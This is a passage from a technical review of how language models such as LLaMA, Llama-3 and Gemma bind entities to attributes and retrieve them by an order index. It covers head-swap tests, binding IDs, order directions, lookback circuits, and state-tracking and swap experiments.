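For each pair of heads, they swapped the query and key matrices between the two heads in one run, and the value and output matrices in another. After each swap, they measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the intact model. The distance between the heads is the average of the two results, calculated on 40 prompts.

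A silhouette score shows how well a grouping fits these distances. For one head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A positive score means the head is more interchangeable with its own group than with any other. For example, if $a$ is 0.10 and $b$ is 0.12, the score is about 0.17. A grouping's score is the average over all its heads.

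| Grouping of the 64 heads | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| Published groups | 0.17 |
| One-pass AI system, average | −0.09 |
| Research agent, average | −0.13 |
| Random groups | −0.24 |

Random groups score below zero because $b$ always refers to whichever other group is nearest. The published groups scored much higher than random groups, and higher than the best grouping from either AI system, which scored −0.08. So the published grouping reflects something real about how the heads behave, even though many individual value fetchers don't fit their description.

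A score of 0.17 is still fairly low, and something other than shared function could explain it. Heads in nearby layers receive similar input, which could make their weights easier to exchange. The selected heads in group C are all in layers 1 to 11, and those in group A are all in layers 14 to 29, so grouping heads by layer alone would separate these two groups. Group A also contains 40 of the 64 heads, so it largely determines the average.

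The swap test measures whether heads are interchangeable, not what information they carry, so it can support a grouping but not the names of the groups. The head-by-head checks covered only group A. The evidence that the position detectors and position transmitters carry an order index still comes from the original patching tests.

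## What does the order index count, and how is it stored?

The position test did not show whether a signal like "third" means the third clause, the third box or a fixed number of tokens from the start. To tell these apart, researchers have to alter the list so that the counts no longer match.

### Eleven changes to the list

Prakash and colleagues altered the alternate prompt in eleven ways and left the original prompt alone. Each time, they patched the five position transmitters that DCM had selected and counted how often the model gave the target, normally the object at the matching place in the original list:

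| Change to the alternate prompt | Share of answers matching the target |
|---|---|
| No commas between clauses | 0.38 |
| Extra words between object and box | 0.38 |
| Extra comma after each object | 0.36 |
| Filler text at the start | 0.35 |
| Filler text at the end | 0.34 |
| Extra clause at the end | 0.31 |
| Extra clause at the start | 0.25 |
| Three extra box names before the queried clause | 0.20 |
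| Queried clause negated | 0.18 |
| Queried clause reversed | 0.16 |
| Target taken from the wrong clause | 0.16 |

The two changes at the start of the list are the most useful pair. In the published examples, the original list contains a document, a pot, a magnet, a game, a bill, a cross and a map, in that order.

One alternate prompt opens with the filler "There are a bunch of boxes containing objects" and then asks about the third box in its list. The target answer after patching was "magnet", the third object, and answers matched their targets about as often in this test as when only the commas changed. If the heads counted tokens, patching should have moved the answer past the magnet to the game or something later, because the filler adds about nine tokens, more than a whole clause.

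Another alternate prompt opens with an extra clause that adds only seven tokens, and asks about the fifth of its eight boxes. The target was "game", the fourth object, which is right only if the heads ignore the extra clause. If they count it, the answer should be "bill". The score fell to 0.25, so the extra clause seems to affect the count in a way that a longer piece of filler does not. Prakash and colleagues don't report how often the answer changed to "bill", which would have been more direct evidence.

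An extra clause at the end had less effect, as expected if the count runs from the start. The phrase "there are three additional boxes, Box PP, Box BB and Box AA" added box names without putting anything in the boxes. It lowered the score further than an extra clause did, so a box may disturb the count even when it holds no object.

Reversing or negating the queried clause almost eliminated the transfer, even though the clause kept its place in the list. From these results, Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model enumerates the associations between objects and boxes from the start and also tracks what each association means. They say the question needs more work.

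The evidence about meaning is weaker. The reversed clause, "Box C contains the disk", matches the wording of the question, so the model could answer by matching text, which the reordered task was designed to prevent. In that case, the position transmitters might have little to pass on. In the negated clause, the wheel is *not* in Box G, so the question "Box G contains the" has no right answer.

The best score is only 0.38, and the table has no row for an unaltered list, so it's unclear how much the harmless changes lowered the score. Chance is 0.14, and aiming at the wrong clause gave 0.16, so the scores for reversed and negated clauses amount to almost no transfer. (The printed example for the extra comma also has a target one place off, but the high score for that change suggests a mistake in the example.) *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) also describes a model that falls back on a noisy positional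 mechanism when it can't use other cues.

### Counting facts or counting names

In the box task, each clause introduces one box, so counting clauses usually gives the same result as counting boxes. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) separated the two with lists such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but is in the second fact.

Zhou recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and averaged it separately for questions about each place in the list. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much later model than LLaMA-7B, 96.2% of questions about people in Carol's situation produced a residual stream closer to the average for their fact's place than to the average for their name's place.

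This supports the idea that the order index counts statements rather than names. The effect of the empty boxes in LLaMA-7B fits this idea less well, unless that model treats the phrase introducing them as one or more statements. The two models may also count differently.

Zhou then tested whether the pattern affects the answer by taking the average difference between questions about two places in the order and adding it to the residual stream in a new four-fact list. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this moved the answer to the intended fact in 36.2% of cases, compared with at most 0.01% for random vectors of the same length. Replacing the state with the one the model produces for the other question moved the answer in 91.9% of cases, so the shared order signal accounts for a limited part of what the model uses.

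### Binding IDs

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that language models mark each entity and its attribute with the same "binding ID", an abstract label that doesn't depend on the words. Its experiments mostly used LLaMA-30B, a larger version of LLaMA-7B, and short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand.

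Suppose entity $e$ and attribute $a$ form pair number $k$. In this account, the model represents them as

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The first term in each sum represents the content, such as "Alice" or "France", and the second represents the binding ID. An entity and its attribute share the number $k$, but their ID vectors can differ. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks up the attribute whose ID has the same $k$ as hers.

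If the IDs really are added to the content, arithmetic should be able to exchange them. Feng and Steinhardt couldn't observe $b_A(k)$ directly, but they could estimate the difference between the IDs of the first and second attributes by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the representation of "France" and subtracted it from that of "Thailand", leaving the words as they were. The model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. They did the same with the entities, and then with both together, which should restore the original pairs:

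| IDs exchanged | Accuracy on first person | Accuracy on second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Attributes | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Entities | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracy here is how often the model's choice between the two attributes matches the original text, so a score near zero means that the model switched the pairs. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or above.

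These effects are much cleaner than the transfer in the box task, but the setting is easier. There are two pairs instead of seven, the intervention changes the stored representations across all layers rather than the output of five heads, and the scoring corrects for any general preference between the attributes.

Feng and Steinhardt also changed the apparent token positions of the entities, moving them past each other while keeping their representations the same. The model's answers hardly changed, so it relied on the IDs during the lookup, not on distance in tokens. This doesn't show how the model assigned the IDs, because the model had already assigned them before the positions changed.

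Binding IDs also don't require the pair to share a clause. In one version of the task, the text reads "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". Feng and Steinhardt took ID differences from this wording and used them in the ordinary version with three pairs, after erasing the original IDs. Accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for IDs from the ordinary version and 0.33 by chance. IDs from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71. If these IDs are the order index, the index can't simply be a label for the clause.

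#### Why nearby IDs are a problem

Feng and Steinhardt next tested ID vectors that the model doesn't produce itself. In LLaMA-13B, they erased the difference between two pairs, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added new IDs made by mixing the real ones. The model could again tell which attribute belonged to which person when the two new IDs were far apart, but accuracy stayed near 50% when they were close together.

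The IDs therefore behave like locations in a continuous space, and the model distinguishes them by distance. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that attention heads compare them, since the product of a head's query and key can measure how well two vectors match. A value fetcher in LLaMA-7B could make this comparison using the signal from the position transmitters. If the IDs for the third and fourth clauses are close, a slightly inaccurate signal would make the fetcher select the neighbouring object. Zhou likewise found that the patterns for later facts are close together, while the first fact is the easiest to retrieve.

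Models don't always use binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in a 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model doing a multiple-choice task. The prompt assigned letters to two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". Replacing the representations at the end of each option with those from a second prompt was enough to change which letter the model associated with the option, even though the tokens there were identical in both prompts. The model had apparently stored the letter and the option together, with no intermediate label.

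### A direction for order

Feng and Steinhardt numbered the pairs but didn't claim that ID 2 has to lie between ID 1 and ID 3. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for a part of the representation that encodes order itself. They used the seven-box task and worked mainly with Llama-2-7B, the successor to LLaMA-7B.

They collected the residual stream at the box label in the question, where LLaMA-7B's position detectors act, over a set of 1,000 samples. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. With one vector per row of a matrix $M$, PCA gives

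$$M = U \Sigma V^{T}$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions, and the first two form the rows of a matrix $B$, so $Bx$ reduces a vector $x$ of thousands of numbers to two coordinates. In the middle layers, especially layer 8, boxes with the same place in the list clustered together, and the clusters lay in order along a single direction, even though Dai and colleagues had not given PCA any information about the order.

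To test whether the model uses this direction, they asked about the first box and edited its label's representation:

$$x^{*} = x + \alpha B^{T}(Bx + \beta v)$$

Here $v$ is the size of one step along the order direction, $\beta$ is the number of steps, from 0 to 6, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. One step should move the answer to the second object, two steps to the third, and so on. (The edit is not a pure shift, because the term $Bx$ also enlarges whatever the vector already contains in these two directions.)

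In one published example, the list runs coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch, meat, and the question asks about the box with the coffee. With one to six steps along the direction, Llama-2-7B answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". The answers follow the order of the list, except that they repeat the map and skip the coat. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list occupies a range along the direction, so a fixed-size step can stay within one range or jump over the next.

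The averages were more regular. Each object's logit peaked at roughly the number of steps that should select it, and after three steps the fourth object was the most common answer. Five other templates, in which people sell, apply, move, bring or push things, gave similar results. So did these models, with different settings:

| Model | Layer edited | Step size $v$ | Strength $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
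| Llama-2-7B | 8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10 | 0.65 | 2.0 |
| FLoat-7B | 10 | 2.55 | 5.0 |

Dai and colleagues also found the direction in two models from other developers, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They report that the edit raised the fifth object's logit by up to about 10 in FLoat-7B and about 5 in Llama-2-7B, and suggest that fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to the order direction. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the edit to FLoat-7B was stronger and in a different layer, and FLoat-7B was fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B, not Llama-2-7B.

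#### Order or token position

In ordinary lists, later boxes are also further from the start in tokens, so a direction that tracks one will track the other. Dai and colleagues used three controls to separate them:

- They put filler of varying length, such as "I will find out that", before the list. The value along the direction correlated strongly with the box's place in the list and hardly at all with the length of the filler.
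- They inserted copies of a fixed clause, such as "the PC is in Box Z", so that boxes at different places in the order had the same token position. The boxes still spread out in order along the direction.
- They put a long run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") between the first and second clauses. If a step meant moving a certain number of tokens, it should now have led to an interjection, but the edit still moved the answer to the later objects as before.

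The last control is the strongest because it tests the effect on the answer. Dai and colleagues treat copies of the repeated clause as a single entity, so a box after two copies is still the second distinct box. If the order direction follows this rule, repeating a statement doesn't advance the model's count. However, their evidence is a plot of the clusters, not a test of the model's answers.

The direction also appeared when the text stated no relation between objects and boxes, as in "the bell and Box F are scattered around". The positions of objects and boxes along it remained strongly correlated. The direction therefore seems to record order whether or not the text links an object to a box. In LLaMA-7B, by contrast, the transfer largely failed for negated clauses. The two findings are compatible if the model stores the order in both cases but uses it for a lookup only when the clause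 says that the box contains something.

Dai and colleagues did not identify the heads that create this subspace or the circuit that uses it, and they studied only tokens in the question. LLaMA-7B's position detectors may write along this direction, since they are in layers 1 to 13 and the edit worked best in layers 7 to 15, but neither study showed that they do.

#### Matching queries with keys

If a late head finds an object by its order index, the object's key must carry a matching signal. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a way to find such signals inside attention heads. For a query $q$, they compare a key $k^{+}$ that matches it on one feature with a key $k^{-}$ that doesn't, holding everything else fixed:

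$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,(k^{+})^{T}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,(k^{-})^{T}]$$

The main directions of $\Delta C$ show where the head represents that feature in its queries and in its keys. Lee and colleagues trained small attention heads on an artificial lookup task and found that swapping two keys' coordinates along these directions moved attention from one token to the other. They then used the method to find low-dimensional binding signals in the queries and keys of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

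Model families may differ in how they divide binding information between queries and keys. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reports that Llama models carry this information mainly in the keys, while Google's Gemma models show it clearly in both.

### From a line to a grid

A single index is enough when each box holds one object. It isn't enough when the text says several things about each person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied short stories with three entities and four relations, for a total of twelve attributes. One of them contains these facts:

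| | 1. Born in | 2. Lives in | 3. Loves | 4. Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brad | Paris | Houston | London | Detroit |
| 2. Gary | Austin | Berlin | Chicago | Portland |
| 3. James | Hamilton | Split | Atlanta | Dallas |

An index meaning "the second person" would lead to four different cities, so to find where Gary lives, the model also needs an index for the relation. Dai and colleagues call each combination of the two indices a cell, so Berlin belongs to cell (2, 2).

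They looked for both indices at the attribute's token in layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using partial least squares. This method resembles PCA but chooses the directions that best predict given labels. Two to five directions were enough to recover the entity index and the relation index almost perfectly. The attributes formed a rough grid when plotted along the top two directions, with entities separated one way and relations the other. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

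The relation index mostly follows the order in which the text introduced the relations. A running count of the cities, with Berlin as the sixth, would also distinguish the twelve attributes, so Dai and colleagues tested which order the index follows. They shuffled the order in which the stories mentioned the second and third entities' attributes, but kept the relation numbers established by the first entity's description. Directions learned from the shuffled stories still predicted the indices in the original ones fairly well, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of about 0.8, and directions learned from the original stories also worked on the shuffled ones.

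Meaning, as well as order, seems to affect where an attribute goes in the grid. Attributes with similar relations, such as jobs that someone "works as" and "serves as", had similar representations in the subspace, while jobs that the person hates were further away.

Zhou found a related result with statements like "Alice loves Bob", where a question can ask who loves or who is loved. The statement's place in the list and which of the two people the question asked for together explained 70% of the relevant variation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

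#### Does the model use the grid?

Dai and colleagues also intervened, because decoding an index doesn't show that the model depends on it. They asked questions by example, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" If Perm is where Sean lives now, the answer should be where Jose lives now. The model has to get the relation from "Perm" and the entity from "Jose".

In the first experiment, Dai and colleagues moved an attribute's representation to points all over the grid. The attribute's logit was highest when the representation was in that attribute's cell and fell as it moved away. Some cells were missing from these maps. They say this is partly because the maps show the space in only two dimensions.

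They then distorted the representations along the grid's directions, and accuracy fell sharply as the distortion grew. Distortions in a random subspace had little or no effect.

In the most specific test, Dai and colleagues shifted one index by one place. They changed the relation index at "Perm", the entity index at "Jose", or either index at the final token. Each shift lowered the logit of the original answer and raised the logit of the answer in the neighbouring cell. This is good evidence that the two indices can act separately, although a change in logits is weaker evidence than a count of how often the answer switches.

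The evidence that different subjects share one grid is less convincing. For instance, directions learned from stories about cities didn't always work for stories about jobs. Dai and colleagues got better results by adding a correction vector, but they calculated a separate one for each cell of the grid. As they acknowledge, the correction can therefore supply some of the index information that the test is supposed to find. In some cases, the correction alone predicted the indices better than the uncorrected representation did.

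The two-index account doesn't yet include a circuit comparable to the one in LLaMA-7B. Dai and colleagues patched individual heads at the final token and found a fairly small set, mostly in the middle layers, that affected the answer. Mean-ablating those heads reduced accuracy much more than ablating random ones. They did not trace how the two indices pass from head to head, or how the model assigns them as it processes the text.

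## Do later Llama models retrieve by order index too?

LLaMA-7B's circuit only has to handle a fixed list. Researchers have since looked for order-based retrieval in newer and larger Llama models, using tasks in which characters know only part of a story, or boxes gain, lose and swap objects before the question is asked. These tasks require extra steps, so the later models probably don't use an exact copy of the LLaMA-7B circuit, but some parts of it do seem to recur.

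### Pointers, addresses and payloads

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 80 layers. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The answer to "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" is "beer". Neither character sees what the other does, so the answer to the same question about the cup is "unknown".

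The task is too hard for many smaller models. Llama-2-7B answered about 1% of the questions correctly, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 72% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 95%. The experiments used only stories that the model under study answered correctly, so they don't explain why it sometimes fails.

Prakash and colleagues describe the computation as a series of "lookbacks". In a lookback, the model makes two copies of one piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits in the residual stream of an earlier token, alongside a payload that the model may use later. The other, the pointer, sits at the later token where the model uses the payload. An attention head at the later token computes its query from the pointer, and the earlier token's key depends on the address. Because the query and key match, the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later one through its value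 matrix.

In these stories, the reference information is an order index. Bob, the bottle and the beer are the first character, container and drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are the second. To answer the question about Bob and the bottle, the model performs two lookbacks:

1. **Binding lookback.** While processing the story, the model copies the order indexes of "Bob" and "bottle" to the token "beer", where together they form an address. The payload is the beer's own order index, "first drink". When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their indexes to the final token as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "beer", and attention brings "first drink" to the final token.
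2. **Answer lookback.** "First drink" now serves as a pointer. It matches the same index at "beer", which acts as the address, and this time the payload is the word "beer".

So the model retrieves from "beer" twice, once to get its place in the order and once to get the word itself. Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model might learn this roundabout method because it processes the story before the question, and addresses stored beside useful information can be used to answer many different questions later.

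### Catching the index before it becomes a word

Prakash and colleagues replaced the final token's residual stream with the one from another story to find out what the token holds at each layer. The other story reverses the order of the characters and containers and has new drinks. In the published example, the answer is "coffee", the second drink, in the original story and "tea", the first drink, in the other.

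If the final token already holds the word, patching should change the answer to "tea". If it holds only the index "first", the answer should become "beer". That is the first drink in the original story, but it is not the correct answer to either prompt. Patching between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer". After layer 56, it produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The answer lookback therefore happens between layers 52 and 56.

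This experiment uses the same logic as the position test in LLaMA-7B, where patching the position transmitters produced the target at most 38% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable because the newer experiment replaces everything at the final token, instead of just the output of five heads, and leaves out the questions the model gets wrong.

It also has only two drinks, so if the model's answer changes but stays on topic, it will almost always be the other drink. Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments with three characters, containers and drinks and found the same pattern, but only in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Short lists also favour an order index. According to *Mixing Mechanisms*, retrieval by position works well near the start and end of a context but becomes unreliable in the middle, and a list of two or three items has at most one item in the middle.

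To test the binding lookback, Prakash and colleagues swapped the drinks' order indexes without changing the words. They reversed the story's two sentences, so that "coffee" became the first drink and "beer" the second. They then copied the vector at each drink word in the reversed story to the same word in the original. The model switched its answer to the other drink, most reliably when they patched layers 33 to 38.

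Another pair of experiments tested whether the pointer and the address come from the same source. The researchers first exchanged the order indexes at the characters and containers. If both the pointer and the address come from these tokens, they should change together and still match, so the answer should stay the same. It mostly did. The researchers then repeated the exchange but held the vectors at the drinks fixed, so only the pointer could change. In layers 20 to 34, this made the model switch to the other drink. If the characters and containers had supplied only the pointer, the answer would have switched both times.

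The same experiments gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The answer pointer also appeared in similar layers when Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered questions from BigToM, an existing collection of more varied belief stories, but the directions that encoded it were quite different from those in the Bob and Carla stories. The model seems to perform the same step in both settings but to represent "first" differently in each.

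### How the lookbacks fit the four head groups

Prakash and colleagues patched whole residual streams rather than individual heads, so they have no list of heads to set beside the LLaMA-7B circuit. (They did find, from the weights alone, that heads in later layers are best placed to read the answer pointer.) The two accounts can still be compared step by step:

| Step in the lookback account | Location in Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Closest group in LLaMA-7B |
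|---|---|---|
| Store an address beside the payload | Drinks in the story, layers 33–38 | None confirmed |
| Get an order index for each name in the question | Character and container in the question | C, position detector |
| Carry the pointer to the final token | Final token, by layer 34 | B, position transmitter |
| Use the pointer to fetch the drink's index | Final token, around layer 34 | None |
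| Use that index to fetch the word | Final token, layers 52–56 | A, value fetcher |

The two mechanisms match most closely at the end of the circuit, where the signal from the position transmitters to the value fetchers works much like an answer pointer. The position detectors also have a plausible counterpart, since "Bob" in the question must get an index from "Bob" in the story.

LLaMA-7B has no equivalent of the extra lookup in the middle, probably because the box task doesn't need one. A question about Bob and the bottle combines two indexes, whereas "Box F contains the" involves only one.

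Word order also differs. The character and container come before the drink, so the token "beer" can store copies of their indexes. But "apple" comes before "F", so it can't store anything copied from "F". If value fetchers find "apple" by its order index, it must have got that index some other way, and the LLaMA-7B study didn't identify the heads responsible.

The lookback account doesn't explain the structure readers either. They don't seem to carry an order index, even though they act where one might expect an address to form.

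### Putting a second object in the box

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on computer code. They kept the object-first wording of the seven-box list and added operations that change what the boxes contain. If the peach is in Box 1 and the text then says "Put the watch into Box 1", the model should name both objects as the contents of Box 1.

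Using path patching, they looked for one circuit that retrieves the peach from the list and another that retrieves the watch from the "put" sentence. Both have four groups of heads with roles like those in LLaMA-7B:

| Group | Heads in list circuit | Heads in "put" circuit | Overlap between circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fetches the object | 45 | 37 | Highest |
| B, passes position to A | 26 | 20 | Moderate |
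| C, passes position to B | 25 | 40 | Little |
| D, reads the statement about the box | 10 | 21 | Little |

Groups A and B act at the final token in both circuits, so it makes sense that the circuits share more heads in these groups. The earlier stages process two kinds of statement, "The peach is in Box 1" and "Put the watch into Box 1", and the model mostly uses different heads for each.

Different heads can still do the same job. To test this, Tang and colleagues replaced one group of heads in a circuit with the corresponding group from the other circuit, then checked whether the right object was still among the model's top two predictions. Group D scored highest, even though its two versions share few heads. They conclude that both versions bind an object to a box. But replacing a group that matters little would also leave the score high, and group D mattered little in LLaMA-7B.

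The path-patching search has a weakness as evidence about position. In the published example, the second prompt changes only the objects. A head that passed on nothing except "the second clause" would have almost the same output on both prompts, so the search could miss it. Tang and colleagues therefore needed a separate test of what reaches the final token:

| | List | "Put" sentences | Contents of Box 1 |
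|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | apple in Box 1, jade in Box 2, … | map in Box 3, photo in Box 1 | apple, photo |
| Alternate prompt | cake in Box 3, orange in Box 1, … | pear in Box 1, pin in Box 3 | orange, pear |

Both prompts ask about Box 1. In the alternate prompt, Box 1 comes second in the list and first among the "put" sentences. When the researchers patched the final token in the middle layers, the original prompt's predictions moved towards "jade" and "map", the objects in those places. The shared label can't explain this shift. The test doesn't show whether the model starts a new count for the "put" sentences, because seven clauses come before them in both prompts.

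Tang and colleagues then searched for the directions in the residual stream that carry this information. They trained one mask to redirect the object from the list and another to redirect the object from the "put" sentence. Each mask worked about equally well for both objects, and the two sets of directions overlapped strongly in layers 15 to 25. So two mostly different sets of early heads seem to deliver positions in a common form that the later heads can use. The researchers found similar results in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

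These circuits explain only part of the answer, because the path-patching experiments traced only the first prediction. The first object CodeLlama-13B names is correct 91% of the time, but it gives the box's complete contents only 19% of the time. It usually names either what was listed in the box or what the operation added, and rarely both.

### Does the model keep an updated picture of the boxes?

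If the model updated its representation of every box as it went along, retrieving the answer would be simple, and an order index from the original text would be less useful. Tang and colleagues looked for these updated representations with linear probes, simple classifiers that they trained on the residual stream at the final "the".

Probes predicting whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 0.9 accuracy on objects mentioned in the text, compared with 0.5 by chance. Probes predicting which box each object was in stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 by chance. So by the end, the final token contains information about the queried box but little about where the other objects are.

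The figure of 0.9 overstates the first result. Most of the mentioned objects are not in the queried box, so a probe can score well by usually predicting that an object is absent. These probes identified 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be there were in it.

Tang and colleagues also probed the box labels inside the operations, since the model doesn't obviously need to collect the whole state of the world at the final token. Those probes found only 29% of a box's current contents, with a precision of 13%. A linear probe can miss information stored in another form, but these results suggest that the model assembles most of the answer after it reaches the question.

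Removing an object works differently from adding one. The model puts a tag on the object's token in the removal sentence, and the tag makes the model less likely to name that object for any box. Suppose the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove it from Box 0. The instruction should have no effect, but CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the hat from Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%.

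### Swapping two boxes

Oh and Demberg studied swaps, which change two boxes at once. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the question is what R contains.

Oh and Demberg propose that when two boxes swap contents, the model keeps the original bindings and applies the swap during retrieval, rather than rewriting what it has stored about both boxes. A question about either swapped box would then use the other's index, and a question about any other box would still use its own.

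To answer the question about Box R, the model would start with the index "first", change it to "second", and fetch the second object from the original list, the sock.

Patching supports this order of events. Replacing the activations just after the swap sentence affected the answer for only one of the three boxes, while replacing them at the final token had a stronger effect for all three.

Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, found related evidence in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using short pieces of code. In one example, $a=14$, $b=18$, $c=20$ and $d=11$, and the next line sets $a$ to $b+1$, so the answer is 19. They replaced the keys and values at that line with ones from a run where it read $a=c+1$. The model then gave the answer based on $c$ (21 in this example) on 64% of items, compared with under 1% without the replacement. The effect disappeared when they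 also hid the line that gives the value of $c$. The keys and values at the operation line evidently determine where the model reads, and it then gets the number from there.

The same study tested swapped boxes with the original descriptions hidden, so that only the swap sentence could supply the contents. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two other models answered at most 6% of these questions. Wu and Shomali then trained a small add-on that changed only how the model reads its stored keys and values, and recovered between 75% and 100% of the answers. The keys and values stored for the swap sentence therefore hold enough information to recover the result, but without the add-on, the model rarely uses it. Neither experiment shows that the model locates the source by an order index, because the operation line could pass on the name "c" instead.

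### A circuit for swaps in Llama-3.1-8B

To identify the heads involved, Oh and Demberg worked backwards from the output with path patching, as in the LLaMA-7B study, but for five stages. They then pruned heads that contributed less than 1%. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, this left 40 heads out of 1,024:

| Group | Proposed role | Heads | Layers (of 0–31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, binding anchor | Records the binding at the box in the list | 1 | 5 |
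| D, swap position transmitter | Passes the position through the swap | 2 | 8–10 |
| C, position updater | Directs attention to the updated binding | 4 | 10–13 |
| B, dereferencer | Selects where to read | 25 | 11–26 |
| A, answer retriever | Retrieves the object | 8 | 16–27 |

The model scored 0.84 with every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, compared with 0.99 for the full model. Random sets of 40 heads scored 0.38, which is close to guessing among three, since scoring only compares the logits of the candidate objects. The circuit's faithfulness is about 0.85, lower than the 1.00 in LLaMA-7B. But the full model here is nearly perfect, so removing heads that hurt performance can do little to offset the loss of useful heads missing from the circuit.

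Oh and Demberg next copied each group's attention weights from a prompt in which the relevant clause was in a different place. Copying group B's weights shifted the answer to the object in that place, with a clear effect in both Google's Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. This confirms that the answer depends on where group B attends. It doesn't explain how the heads come to attend there, because copying the weights bypasses the queries and keys.

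### Do the queries and keys match on order?

If group B finds a clause by matching order indexes, changing the index on either side should send its attention elsewhere. To make such changes, Oh and Demberg averaged each head's queries at the final token over many prompts, separately for each place in the list. Writing $\mu^Q(i)$ for the average query when the answer is in place $i$, they changed a query from place $i$ to place $j$ by adding

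$$\mu^Q(j) - \mu^Q(i)$$

They calculated similar differences for the keys at the boxes and objects. Suppose the answer is the sock, in second place, and the aim is to redirect the head to the rabbit, in first place:

- **Change the query.** The query now asks for "first", so the head should attend to the rabbit's clause.
- **Change the keys.** The rabbit's clause now carries "second" and the sock's clause carries "first". The query still asks for "second", so the head should again attend to the rabbit's clause.
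- **Change both.** The query asks for "first", and the sock's clause now carries "first". The head should stay with the sock.

The last case is the most informative, because two changes that each redirect the head should cancel out when combined. The table gives the results for group B. The attention columns give the change in the natural log of the ratio of attention to the new place to attention to the original one, so 2.66 means the ratio grew about 14-fold. The answer columns give the change in the new object's logit relative to the original object's.

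| Change | Gemma-2-9B, attention | Gemma-2-9B, answer | Llama-3.1-8B, attention | Llama-3.1-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 3.51 | 1.20 | 2.92 |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | 1.57 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

In Gemma-2-9B, as expected, changing either the query or the keys alone strongly redirects attention, while changing both hardly moves it. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the query has no more effect than adding a random vector. Changing the keys does redirect attention, but also changing the query does not bring it back. Oh and Demberg therefore place Llama's binding information mainly in the keys.

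The evidence for index matching is therefore weaker in Llama than in Gemma, but the experiment may have missed it. Attention depends on the product of a query and a key, and the keys alone don't identify the clause the question is about. If changing the keys redirects attention from the right clause to another one, whichever clause is right, the query must already contain information that specifies the right one. That information may be in a form that the difference between two averages doesn't capture. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their method could underestimate the mechanism if the information isn't approximately linear.

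Zhou's experiments give a reason to suspect this. Adding the average difference between two places redirected 84.1% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers, but only about a third of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's. In layers 17 to 21 of the Llama model, which fall within group B's range, adding this difference almost never worked. But copying the entire residual stream from a question about another list still moved the answer to the corresponding place in 30% to 36% of cases. These layers evidently still encoded the place, but no longer as a simple difference shared by all lists.

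The answer columns also make the contrast between the two models less clear. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the query and keys together shifts the answer by 1.05, about as much as a random vector does, so the effects on the answer do cancel. The attention that doesn't return may go mostly to box labels. When Oh and Demberg changed only the keys at the boxes, attention moved by 1.59 but the answer didn't change (−0.02). Changing only the keys at the objects moved attention by 0.78 and the answer by 2.70.

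Lee and colleagues found more direct signs of matching in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied nine heads that often attend to the correct box in lists of nine objects in boxes. In these heads, two or three directions typically represented order in both the queries and the keys, and the query directions lined up with the key directions. Swapping the keys' coordinates along these directions moved some of the attention to another box. To move most of it, they also had to swap the coordinates along the directions that represent the name of the object in the question. They intervened only on the keys, so they didn't repeat the test that failed for Oh and Demberg.

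### What recurs across the models

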